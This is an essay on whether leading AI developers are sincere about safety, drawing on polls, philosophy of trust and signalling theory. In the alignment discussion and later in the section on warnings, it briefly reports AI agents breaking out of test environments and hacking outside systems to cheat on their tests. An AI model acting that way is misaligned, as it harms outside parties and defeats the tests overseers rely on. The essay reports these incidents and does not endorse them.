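# Do the leading AI companies have the right values, and how far should the public trust their stated intentions on safety?

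## What do the leading AI companies say they intend, and does the public believe them?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build many of the world's most capable AI systems. Their leaders say this technology could do catastrophic harm and that they are trying to develop it safely. Outsiders have reason to care whether they are, since the companies still make most of the decisions about what to train, how to test it and when to release it.

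### The developers and the dangers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is an offshoot of OpenAI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, partly over OpenAI's approach to safety (Gioino, *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, 2026). Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with its own research group in 2023. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads the combined group.

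Several other companies work at or close to the same level. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in AI for its Llama models. Elon Musk started xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in 2023, and it is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Mistral and the Chinese companies release many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the best open models come from Chinese startups, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026), an article for the news site Axios.

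The companies mostly warn about misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance to break into computer systems or make a new pathogen. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot stop. Developers try to prevent loss of control through alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

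Alignment has already failed in small cases. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, wrote in September 2026 that AI agents had broken out of their test environments over the summer and hacked outside systems to cheat on their tests (*Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Council on Foreign Relations). These agents were far from unstoppable, but nobody had intended them to do this, and the containment failed. Americans worry more about misuse. In a Quinnipiac University poll that September, 52 percent of adults said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

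### What the companies say they are for

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the most specific of the stated intentions. In it, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI feared that a late race to AGI would leave no time for precautions, so it made an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be that project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

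OpenAI would itself judge whether the rival shared its values, whether it was careful enough and how close it was to building AGI, so a management that wanted to avoid the clause could probably do so without openly breaking it. Still, the clause described a situation in which the company would stop competing. OpenAI also sought credit for the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement that cited it, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

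It is now unclear whether the clause still stands. In April 2026, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) restated the mission and set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman does not mention the clause, although he promises in the same text to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's operating principles change. In June, OpenAI (2026) described the five as the principles that guide its work. The nearest thing to the old promise is that Altman expects OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This leaves room for a halt, but it does not specify what would trigger one or commit OpenAI to helping a rival build AGI first. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the promise to step aside, yet the Charter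 was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

Another change, to OpenAI's mission statement, probably got more press attention than it deserved. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the versions in the OpenAI nonprofit's tax filings and found that by 2024 only one sentence remained, with no mention of safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported this as the removal of the word "safely". But the remaining sentence is almost word for word the mission in the 2018 Charter, and the Charter's version did not include "safely" either. OpenAI had put safety into separate commitments, and what happens to those commitments matters more than the wording of the mission.

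Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which developers have to compete over whose systems are safest and most secure. It aims to set the standard by competing at the frontier and to push rivals to adopt its safety practices. The company says in passing that "the market agrees" that safety matters. The strategy depends heavily on this being true, because rivals have much less reason to copy those practices if customers do not pay for safety.

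Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. That promise is so general that it would be hard to show the company had broken it, and the same is true of most of Anthropic's page. All three companies make firmer promises in their safety frameworks, which are published rules for how they test models for dangerous abilities and how they respond when they find any.

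### The case for building it anyway

People who believe the warnings about powerful AI but still build it have a serious argument. They say it is coming whatever any single company does, because the rewards are enormous and too many companies and states are already trying to build it. If careful people stay out, less careful people will decide how it arrives. They also argue that careful people can do little from outside the industry. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

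The blogger Philipp Dubach explains how Anthropic's place at the frontier is supposed to make the whole industry safer. In his account, a frontier laboratory can hire the best alignment researchers, publish its safety practices and speak to policymakers with some authority. Rivals then see the practices working and copy them. OpenAI also made a technical argument for working at the frontier. It said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which implies that researchers who stay away from the frontier are studying the wrong systems.

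All of this depends on facts that could change. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 forum post, discussed such reasons (a less careful lab might get there first, or China might, or alignment research might need large models). It asked the companies to say publicly which reasons they relied on and what observations would make them stop. One commenter objected that a company that admitted to a real chance of mass death would lose customers to a competitor that denied it. Another replied that chief executives already said such things in interviews, with no significant losses that he knew of. The Charter's clause was a fair start by the post's standard, but Altman's newer principles leave it out.

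### What the polls measure

Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 3 percent of adults had a lot of trust in them, 21 percent had some, 29 percent had not much, and 45 percent had none at all.

People express less distrust when asked about AI companies than about their leaders. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The overall share was the same in 2024, but since then it has risen from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats and fallen from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans. In September, a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in International Business Times's *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) found that nearly three in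 four thought tech firms were not doing enough to prevent harm.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), often cited on this subject, is less relevant because its question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank with a chatbot, as well as companies like OpenAI. Gallup's partner Bentley University gives the question as "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" In May 2026, only 27 percent of the 3,270 adults surveyed expressed a lot of trust or some, down from 31 percent in 2025.

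Dislike of AI itself is a separate matter, and the results depend more on the wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five random-sample polls, all of which leaned negative. In Pew's poll of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. The gap narrows without a middle option. In October, Ipsos found that 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good, as Political Wire reported in *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) is an exception, with 46 percent favorable and 45 percent unfavorable in early October. A month earlier its figures were 42 and 51, so these opinions may not be very firm. Chatbot use has also grown despite the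 negative views, from 33 percent of adults in 2024 to 49 percent, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

Many people also distrust those who might regulate the companies. In the same Pew survey, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, which is worse than the companies' figure. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee the technology, 28 percent named the tech industry, slightly more than named state governments (26 percent) or Congress (24 percent). Most people do agree on a requirement that does not depend on anyone's good character. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards, even if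 that slowed development.

These are all American polls, and they don't show whether people doubt the companies' sincerity or their ability to deliver. Someone who thinks Altman means every word but cannot deliver would presumably answer "not so much", as would someone who thinks he is lying. The questions also treat the companies as a group. In Pew's survey, 44 percent of adults had used ChatGPT and 6 percent had used Claude, so few respondents can have had a settled opinion of Anthropic.

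### Why people distrust the companies

In an August 2026 post on X, reproduced by Willison (2026), Amodei attributed the public's negative view of AI to "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and did not think that warnings from people like him were the main cause. Ordinary people, he wrote, do not trust companies, governments or the tech industry, and always suspect "some new way to screw them over", for reasons that go back decades. He thought that actually curing cancer would help, but that a cheerful marketing campaign would not, because most people now find the claim that AI will cure cancer deceptive. In his view, by far the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

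Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives some support to the view that the distrust is general. Net trust to use AI responsibly (the share who trust minus the share who do not) was −14 for AI companies, −18 for large tech companies and −22 for news organizations. Amodei's remedy is less convincing, because a cure for cancer would prove that AI is useful without showing whether the people who built it are honest about its risks.

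Gioino drew nearly the opposite lesson. She wrote that airlines had learned by the 1930s to keep every hint of danger out of their advertisements, and that a company that keeps talking about safety reminds people of what could go wrong. That may be sound marketing advice, but it is a perverse guide to whom to trust, because the companies that said least about the risks would seem the most trustworthy.

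Olson's list of reasons, from September 2026, is more concrete. It followed a weekend on which four US developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google) had endorsed a possible pause in development and Amodei had published an essay in favor of pacing, or deliberately slowing AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Olson's first reason was money. Anthropic's leaders think their product might destroy humanity, and they were about to seek $100 billion from investors at a valuation of $2 trillion. Many of the safety organizations that might check the companies employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the models. Business leaders who favor cheap open-weight models fear that new rules would take those models away. In Washington, officials such as the White House adviser David Sacks dismiss calls for oversight as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation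 to serve its own interests. A slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

These reasons are not equally good evidence about the companies. A share sale of that size is a good reason to question motives, but an executive whose costs depend on open-weight models would oppose restrictions even if he trusted Amodei completely. The investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, called Amodei surely sincere and said Amodei's proposals would also be good for his business in the long term. Both can be true, so knowing whether the companies' leaders mean what they say would not settle how far to trust the companies. That also depends on whether the leaders can act on their intentions despite pressure from investors and competitors, and whether the alternatives, including smaller developers and rival states, are any worse.

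## How can an outsider judge a company's values and motives?

A company's values could mean the beliefs of its leaders, the culture of its staff or the priorities its decisions reveal, and these can differ. A chief executive may worry sincerely about loss of control while managers lower down win promotion for shipping models on time. Someone who has met the staff and someone who has only watched the releases could reach opposite conclusions about the same company without either having the facts wrong.

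### Can a company have aims of its own?

In *Group agency* (2011), the philosophers List and Pettit argue that companies, churches and states can be real agents, over and above their members. Part of their case rests on a puzzle about voting. For example, a board of three might agree to release a model only if it is both safe enough and secure against theft. One director thinks it meets both conditions, another thinks it is safe but not secure, and the third thinks it is secure but not safe. Two of the three therefore think it is safe and two think it is secure, but only one thinks the company should release it. The board will release the model if it votes on each condition separately, but not if it votes on the release itself.

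A company can act against the judgment of most of its people, even if they are careful and none of them has lied. Some philosophers accept that groups can be agents but deny that the corporation in a typical scandal is one, so they blame particular people. An outsider who mainly wants to predict what a company will do doesn't need to settle that dispute. It helps to know who can stop a release and how, which an essay by the company's leader may not reveal.

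Culture matters because no procedure covers everything. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a British Academy briefing on corporations, the philosopher Onora O'Neill describes three sorts of company culture. Some undermine honesty and competence, some support only compliance with the law, and in good ones staff also check whether the company is meeting wider standards and speak up when it is not. A culture of mere compliance does very little to protect the public where the law requires little of AI developers.

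### Four questions in one

The question of whether a company has "the right values" also combines four others: whether it is sincere about its aims, competent to achieve them, free to act on them when investors or competitors push the other way, and entitled to make decisions that affect everyone. A company can pass any of these tests and fail the others. The AI agents that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 cast doubt on their developers' competence, however sincere those developers were.

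Good intentions do not entitle someone to go beyond what they were trusted to do, though this is easy to overlook. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents left him in charge of only the child.

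In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar objection to Amodei's September essay on pacing. Karpf has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, and he judges this one less harshly than most. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but won't say the same of Altman or Musk. Even so, he doesn't think Amodei and his peers should set the pace. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, common rules for developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf thinks all three could be good ideas, but that Amodei's versions all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way.

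Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and threatens heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator without that backing, earning a fifth as much as the employees nearby, will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He sees a closer precedent in Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. In a shorter newsletter version, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he says that governments should instead hold AI companies liable when their products hack websites. He expects that strict enforcement would make the companies slow themselves down.

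Karpf is right that sincerity confers no authority, but his argument applies more strongly to some decisions than others. A company needs nobody's permission to slow its own work, and proposing a rule is different from imposing one. Its lack of authority matters more when it decides for everyone that a risk is worth taking, as it does if it trains a model it believes could be catastrophic. Karpf's remedy also needs a government capable of carrying it out, and most Americans doubt that theirs is.

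### Trust and reliance

Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. If someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there, counting on new security guards to scare off the poisoner. They still rely on the shop but may no longer trust it. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their good will. We let them look after something we care about, with some discretion over how, and accept the risk that they will abuse that discretion and hide it. She explicitly allows that the trusted party can be a firm.

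Most of the public is in roughly the same position as those customers but has even less choice, because people who never use a chatbot are still exposed to whatever the models make possible.

In Hardin (2004), *Internet Capital*, the political theorist Russell Hardin describes trust as "encapsulated interest", which does not depend on good will. One party trusts another because the other values their continuing relationship enough to take the first party's interests as partly its own. This fits business customers fairly well. A bank that buys access to Claude can cancel, so Anthropic has a selfish reason to treat the bank properly. The account fits the general public badly, since a patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack has no subscription to cancel. Hardin points out that nobody can have such relationships with vast numbers of others, and that people then turn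 to substitutes such as a professional body that tests competence.

Both accounts have weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* objects to Hardin's with the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasize about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. Critics of Baier's account point out that people trust strangers without presuming any particular good will. *'Trusting-to' and 'trusting-as'* (2022) suggests that whether motives matter depends on the relationship between the parties. Someone stepping into an elevator has little reason to care why its maker went into business. But OpenAI's motives are relevant, because it has asked to be treated as a trustee by claiming a fiduciary duty to humanity.

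*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means competence in a specific domain. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity means sticking to principles which that person finds acceptable, so consistently putting profit first would not count. Someone can have any two of these qualities without the third, and a well-meaning person without ability can do significant harm.

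Mayer and colleagues, writing about one individual's trust in another, predicted that integrity would matter most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from third parties, whereas evidence of benevolence comes from dealing with someone over time. This prediction is also useful for judging companies. Most people will never deal closely with the leaders of a frontier developer, so the company's record of keeping its word is better evidence for them than its founders' warmth.

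People also differ in how readily they trust others they know nothing about. Karpf says nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. Readers who see him as the good guy of AI will find responsible leadership in it, and those who see him as a huckster will find more hucksterism.

O'Neill therefore argues that the goal should be well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust, rather than more trust. More trust would not have helped the investors whom Bernie Madoff swindled for almost two decades. She wants people to judge honesty, competence and reliability in specific matters. She does not think transparency is enough for that, because companies often publish material that outsiders cannot understand or assess.

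### Cheap talk

Statements are weak evidence of sincerity because an insincere company can publish the same ones. Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much information such talk can still carry. In the model, someone who knows a fact sends a message to someone who does not, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. If the two want the same thing, the speaker can reveal everything. When their interests differ somewhat, the speaker can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies, and the ranges get wider as their interests diverge.

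An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the danger from a new model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the company knows the figure. The public wants a level of precaution equal to the danger, while the company wants 0.1 less because precautions cost it money. The public cannot take an exact figure at face value, because the company would then understate it. The company can, however, credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The public then sets precautions at the average danger for the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". If the danger is exactly 0.7, the company wants precautions of 0.6, which is equally far from both levels, so it gains nothing by lying. If the danger is lower, it prefers the milder response, and if the danger is higher, it prefers the stricter one. If the company wanted 0.25 less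 precaution than the public, even this two-way report would not be credible.

In this example, a warning is more informative than a reassurance, because "above" narrows the danger to the top 30 percent of the range, while "below" narrows it only to the bottom 70 percent. This assumes that the company wants fewer precautions than the public does. If alarm about AI attracts investors, or leads to rules that hurt competitors more than they hurt the company, then the company has an incentive to exaggerate the danger, and its warnings deserve more skepticism than its reassurances.

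A company's claims of sincerity are less credible than its claims about danger, because almost any company wants the public to think it sincere whether or not it is. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) cover the case of a speaker who wants the same response whatever the truth. In equilibrium, every message such a speaker sends must benefit it equally. If writing "we put safety first" reliably earned more trust than writing nothing, insincere companies would write it too.

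*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which speakers can lie without penalty, with the opposite extreme, in which listeners can verify what they hear, so speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Most company statements fall somewhere between the two. Investors can sue over a false claim in a share prospectus, so a safety claim there deserves more weight than the same claim in a podcast interview.

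### Costly signals

Some actions can reveal more. The economist Michael Spence explained why in 1973, using education as an example. Employers cannot see which applicants are able, but if studying is harder for the less able, a degree can show ability even when the graduate has learned nothing useful. If a degree were equally hard for everyone to earn, it would not signal which applicants are able.

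For a company, the difference can come from caring about the result. Suppose delaying a model would cost $8 billion in sales and earn public trust worth $5 billion (these figures are invented too). An insincere company would not delay, but a sincere one that values the extra safety at $4 billion would, because the trust and safety together are worth $9 billion to it. If the trust were worth $10 billion, perhaps because it kept regulators away, both companies would delay and the public could no longer tell them apart.

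Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, applied costly signals to AI. (Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.) Their definition is looser than Spence's and covers any statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. They describe four mechanisms:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
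- Sunk costs fall at the start, as when a developer builds large testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, as with sustained verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs also fall at the start, but the sender can offset them over time. Investment in more interpretable models is an example.

A public commitment is a costly signal only if somebody will notice a breach and penalize the company for it. Imbrie and colleagues also warn that audiences misread signals and that companies may think about the costs differently than governments do.

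### How far an act should change one's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why a sacrifice can be better evidence of sincerity than a pledge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that 95 percent of sincere companies and 80 percent of insincere ones would sign a certain safety pledge. Out of 100 companies of each kind, 95 sincere and 80 insincere ones sign, so the chance that a signer is sincere is 95 in 175, or about 54 percent. Suppose also that 60 percent of sincere companies and 15 percent of insincere ones would make a certain sacrifice, such as withholding a profitable product. The chance that a company that makes it is sincere is 60 in 75, or 80 percent.

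| What the company does | Sincere companies that would | Insincere companies that would | Chance that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the pledge | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Refuses the pledge | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Makes the sacrifice | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| Declines the sacrifice | 40% | 85% | 32% |

Refusing to sign the pledge is stronger evidence about a company's values than signing it. Ten signed pledges would raise the probability that a company is sincere to about 85 percent if they were independent evidence, but they are not. A company that signed one for the publicity will probably sign the other nine for the same reason.

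People who disagree about a company may have started with different estimates of how likely it is to be sincere. Someone who started at 10 percent would rise to only 31 percent after seeing the same sacrifice. Or they may disagree about what an insincere company would do. A cynic who thinks 55 percent of insincere companies would make the sacrifice for the publicity should move only from 50 to 52 percent. The second disagreement is more useful because the two sides can argue about what the publicity was worth.

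Karpf cites as evidence that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". An insincere chief executive would certainly take the company public, but a sincere one might too if they believed that the company could do good only at the frontier and needed the money to stay there. If both are about equally likely to do it, going public reveals little about sincerity. It is more relevant to whether the company will still be free to act on its aims once it has public shareholders.

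### A checklist

Nobody has real figures for these percentages. But when a company offers an act as proof of its values, an outsider can ask whether an insincere company would have done the same. Six questions help answer this.

1. What did the act cost? The sum matters relative to the company's size, because an expense that would ruin a startup is trivial for Alphabet.
2. Was it forced? A company that delays a model because it is short of chips, or because a law requires more testing, has revealed nothing about its priorities.
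3. Can the company undo it? A policy that managers can rewrite next year costs them less than a legal restriction that they cannot lift on their own.
4. Who verified it? *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. A company's own figure for its spending on safety is very fakeable.
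5. Would a profit-seeker have done it? Tests that stop a chatbot from embarrassing its customers are good business, and a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would run them too.
6. Who chose the examples? O'Neill warned in a BBC talk, *A Point of View*, that the untrustworthy will withhold or fiddle the evidence, or "smother it in glossy publicity".

A bad answer to the last question can undo good answers to all the others. If an insincere company has ten independent opportunities to make a sacrifice like the earlier one, which 15 percent of insincere companies would make, it has about an 80 percent chance of making at least one that it can publicize. A sincere company is almost certain to make at least one. A single example that the company picked therefore raises the probability that it is sincere from 50 percent to about 55, hardly more than the pledge did. Critics can make the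 same mistake, because a sincere company will almost certainly decline at least one of the ten sacrifices, and a critic looking for a damning example will find it. Both companies and critics can avoid this mistake by settling which decisions count before looking at how they turned out.

### Ulterior motives

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit" and now needed to be even more prudent. Within days, critics offered other explanations. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, read the proposal as a moat against competitors and called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, suggested self-deception.

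Either could be right. But if Amodei had called for faster development, critics could also have blamed that on greed. A large company has so many interests that almost anything it does will serve one of them. Restraint can impress regulators and attract idealistic recruits, and a release brings in revenue. An ulterior motive counts as evidence only if it predicts the act better than sincerity does, and a motive that would explain the opposite act equally well doesn't help predict which one the company will choose. Defenders make the same mistake when they explain every fundraising round and every early release as serving the mission.

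Self-deception is harder to deal with, because the company's leaders would be sincere while their judgment still favored whatever was profitable. Outsiders have no good way to diagnose it, but they can notice when a company's view of what safety requires keeps shifting toward its commercial interest.

Most motives are mixed. Baier's shopkeeper guards his shelves because a poisoning would ruin him, and he may also not want his customers to die. She thinks people can count on both motives, though perhaps on the kinder one only while it does not cost him profits. Amodei states both of his motives in the same essay, where he says that Anthropic set out to show that a company could build carefully and also succeed commercially. Baier proposes testing trust by asking whether it would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. A company that relies on the public not understanding its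 products would fail this test. Amodei's openness counts in his favor, because a company that admits it wants both money and safety loses little when people notice that it wants money.

According to Baier, it can be rational to trust someone with conflicting motives if one is confident that the better ones will win. Outsiders can therefore look at what a company chose when safety and profit conflicted. If Anthropic's race to the top works and customers pay for safety, such conflicts will be rarer, because careful conduct will be good business and insincere companies will be careful too. It will then be harder to tell which companies are sincere, but the answer will matter less until safety becomes expensive again.

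## Do the people who run the companies believe their own warnings?

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said their most capable models were dangerous enough to need regulation and independent testing before release. Executives rarely describe their own products as dangerous, so many people suspect a commercial motive. It is easier to judge whether the leaders believe their warnings than whether they deserve trust, because some of them had warned about AI publicly before they had anything to sell.

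### What a company could gain by warning

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists and rejects the usual cynical explanations for the companies' warnings. One is that the warnings advertise the product, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Another is that newspaper coverage of extinction draws attention away from plagiarism and water use. He says the most popular explanation is that the companies want regulatory capture.

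ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, added a possible financial motive for the warnings, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Analysts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to be trying to win public favor and set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

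Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the distraction argument in the same report. She said that people were once again discussing existential risk at the expense of present dangers, and pointed to military AI systems that "are already used to kill people". The AP's own list of neglected subjects also included AI agents hacking outside systems. That is a poor example, because OpenAI and Anthropic announced those incidents themselves, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts, and some of their safety researchers now cite them as grounds for alarm. Military use is a better example. But sincere warnings could also have the effect on public debate that Shoker describes, and an executive may truly fear extinction while being relieved not to be talking about weapons.

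If fear helped sell AI, more of the people selling it would spread fear. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, has said he never worried about the technology. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta once called fear of an AI takeover more hysterical than valid. OpenAI and Anthropic did not always emphasize the dangers when they needed money, either. In the autumn of 2024, when both companies were seeking investment, Altman published an essay on the future of AI that did not mention extinction, and Amodei published a long one on how well things could go. The louder warnings of 2026 came shortly before the planned share sales and shortly after the hacking incidents, so their timing is consistent with either a sales motive or real concern.

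The companies' prospectuses will not settle whether the people who run them believe their own warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that both companies will have to disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. But lawyers like to list every conceivable risk there, so that nobody can sue over one they left out.

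### Were they worried before they had companies?

Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For expert opinion, he relies mainly on a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. The worry also predates the AI boom. Katja Grace, who led the first of these surveys, reports in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that the median researcher in 2016 already put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5 percent.

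So many people with no shares to sell take the danger seriously. But Alexander doesn't show that they are "just as concerned" as company staff, since he gives no comparable figure for the staff. Grace is not a neutral pollster, because she co-founded AI Impacts, the project behind the surveys, after concluding that AI risk might be the most important thing to work on. Alexander also wrongly says that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had no tie to a major AI company. As Alexander himself writes, Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he quit to warn about AI. Hinton is still a good witness, but he should be counted as a former insider.

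The claim about the leaders' past is strongest for Amodei. Alexander cites a 62-page record of a conversation about strategy, dated October 27, 2013, between Amodei, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry, so he had no product to promote. The conversation is good evidence that he took the danger seriously, but weaker evidence of how likely he thought it was. In a 2017 interview, when he worked at OpenAI, he said he was afraid of an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. Altman wrote in a February 2015 blog post, months before OpenAI began, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

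Alexander's argument is weaker when he calls the plots dumb. The warnings have hurt the companies politically, since President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. But they have not visibly hurt sales. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that business customers were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models and that the company had reached a valuation of $965 billion in May. A cynical executive could reasonably conclude that the harm from issuing warnings was tolerable.

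Alexander's evidence is enough to reject the idea that the leaders made up a danger they do not believe in, but it does not rule out that they sometimes exploit the danger. One of Grace's readers agreed that nobody had invented AI risk as hype, but on whether companies were using it that way wrote, "I can't immediately say no!" Another suggested that people who expect AI to matter enormously are more likely to found AI companies, and that talk of risk also implies a product worth investing in. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, the researcher David Krueger called the public-relations theory "demonstrably false" but thought that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

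Ambition can also influence how people reason from a sincere belief. Someone who has feared AI since 2013 may badly want to be the person who builds it, and may find the arguments for building it unusually persuasive. *What just happened?*, an essay on the AI safety movement, criticizes people who accepted such arguments and almost never called out their misuse. A worried founder surrounded by these people would have heard few objections.

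### What the staff believe

Employees are useful witnesses because they hear what leaders say in private. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Nolan put the number of signers at more than 1,300 by September.

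These people risked little by signing, especially since their bosses signed too, and their signatures didn't commit any company to slow down. The signatures are still good evidence of what they believe, because a marketing plot would have needed help from hundreds of researchers at rival companies, many of whom wrote in personal terms. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for instance, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

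Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who according to Il Sole 24 Ore had signed the same appeal, went further and resigned from Anthropic on September 8 in a thread of seven posts on X. Nolan reports that he criticized OpenAI and Anthropic, his two employers of the past three years, for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure on it, but did not call it fake.

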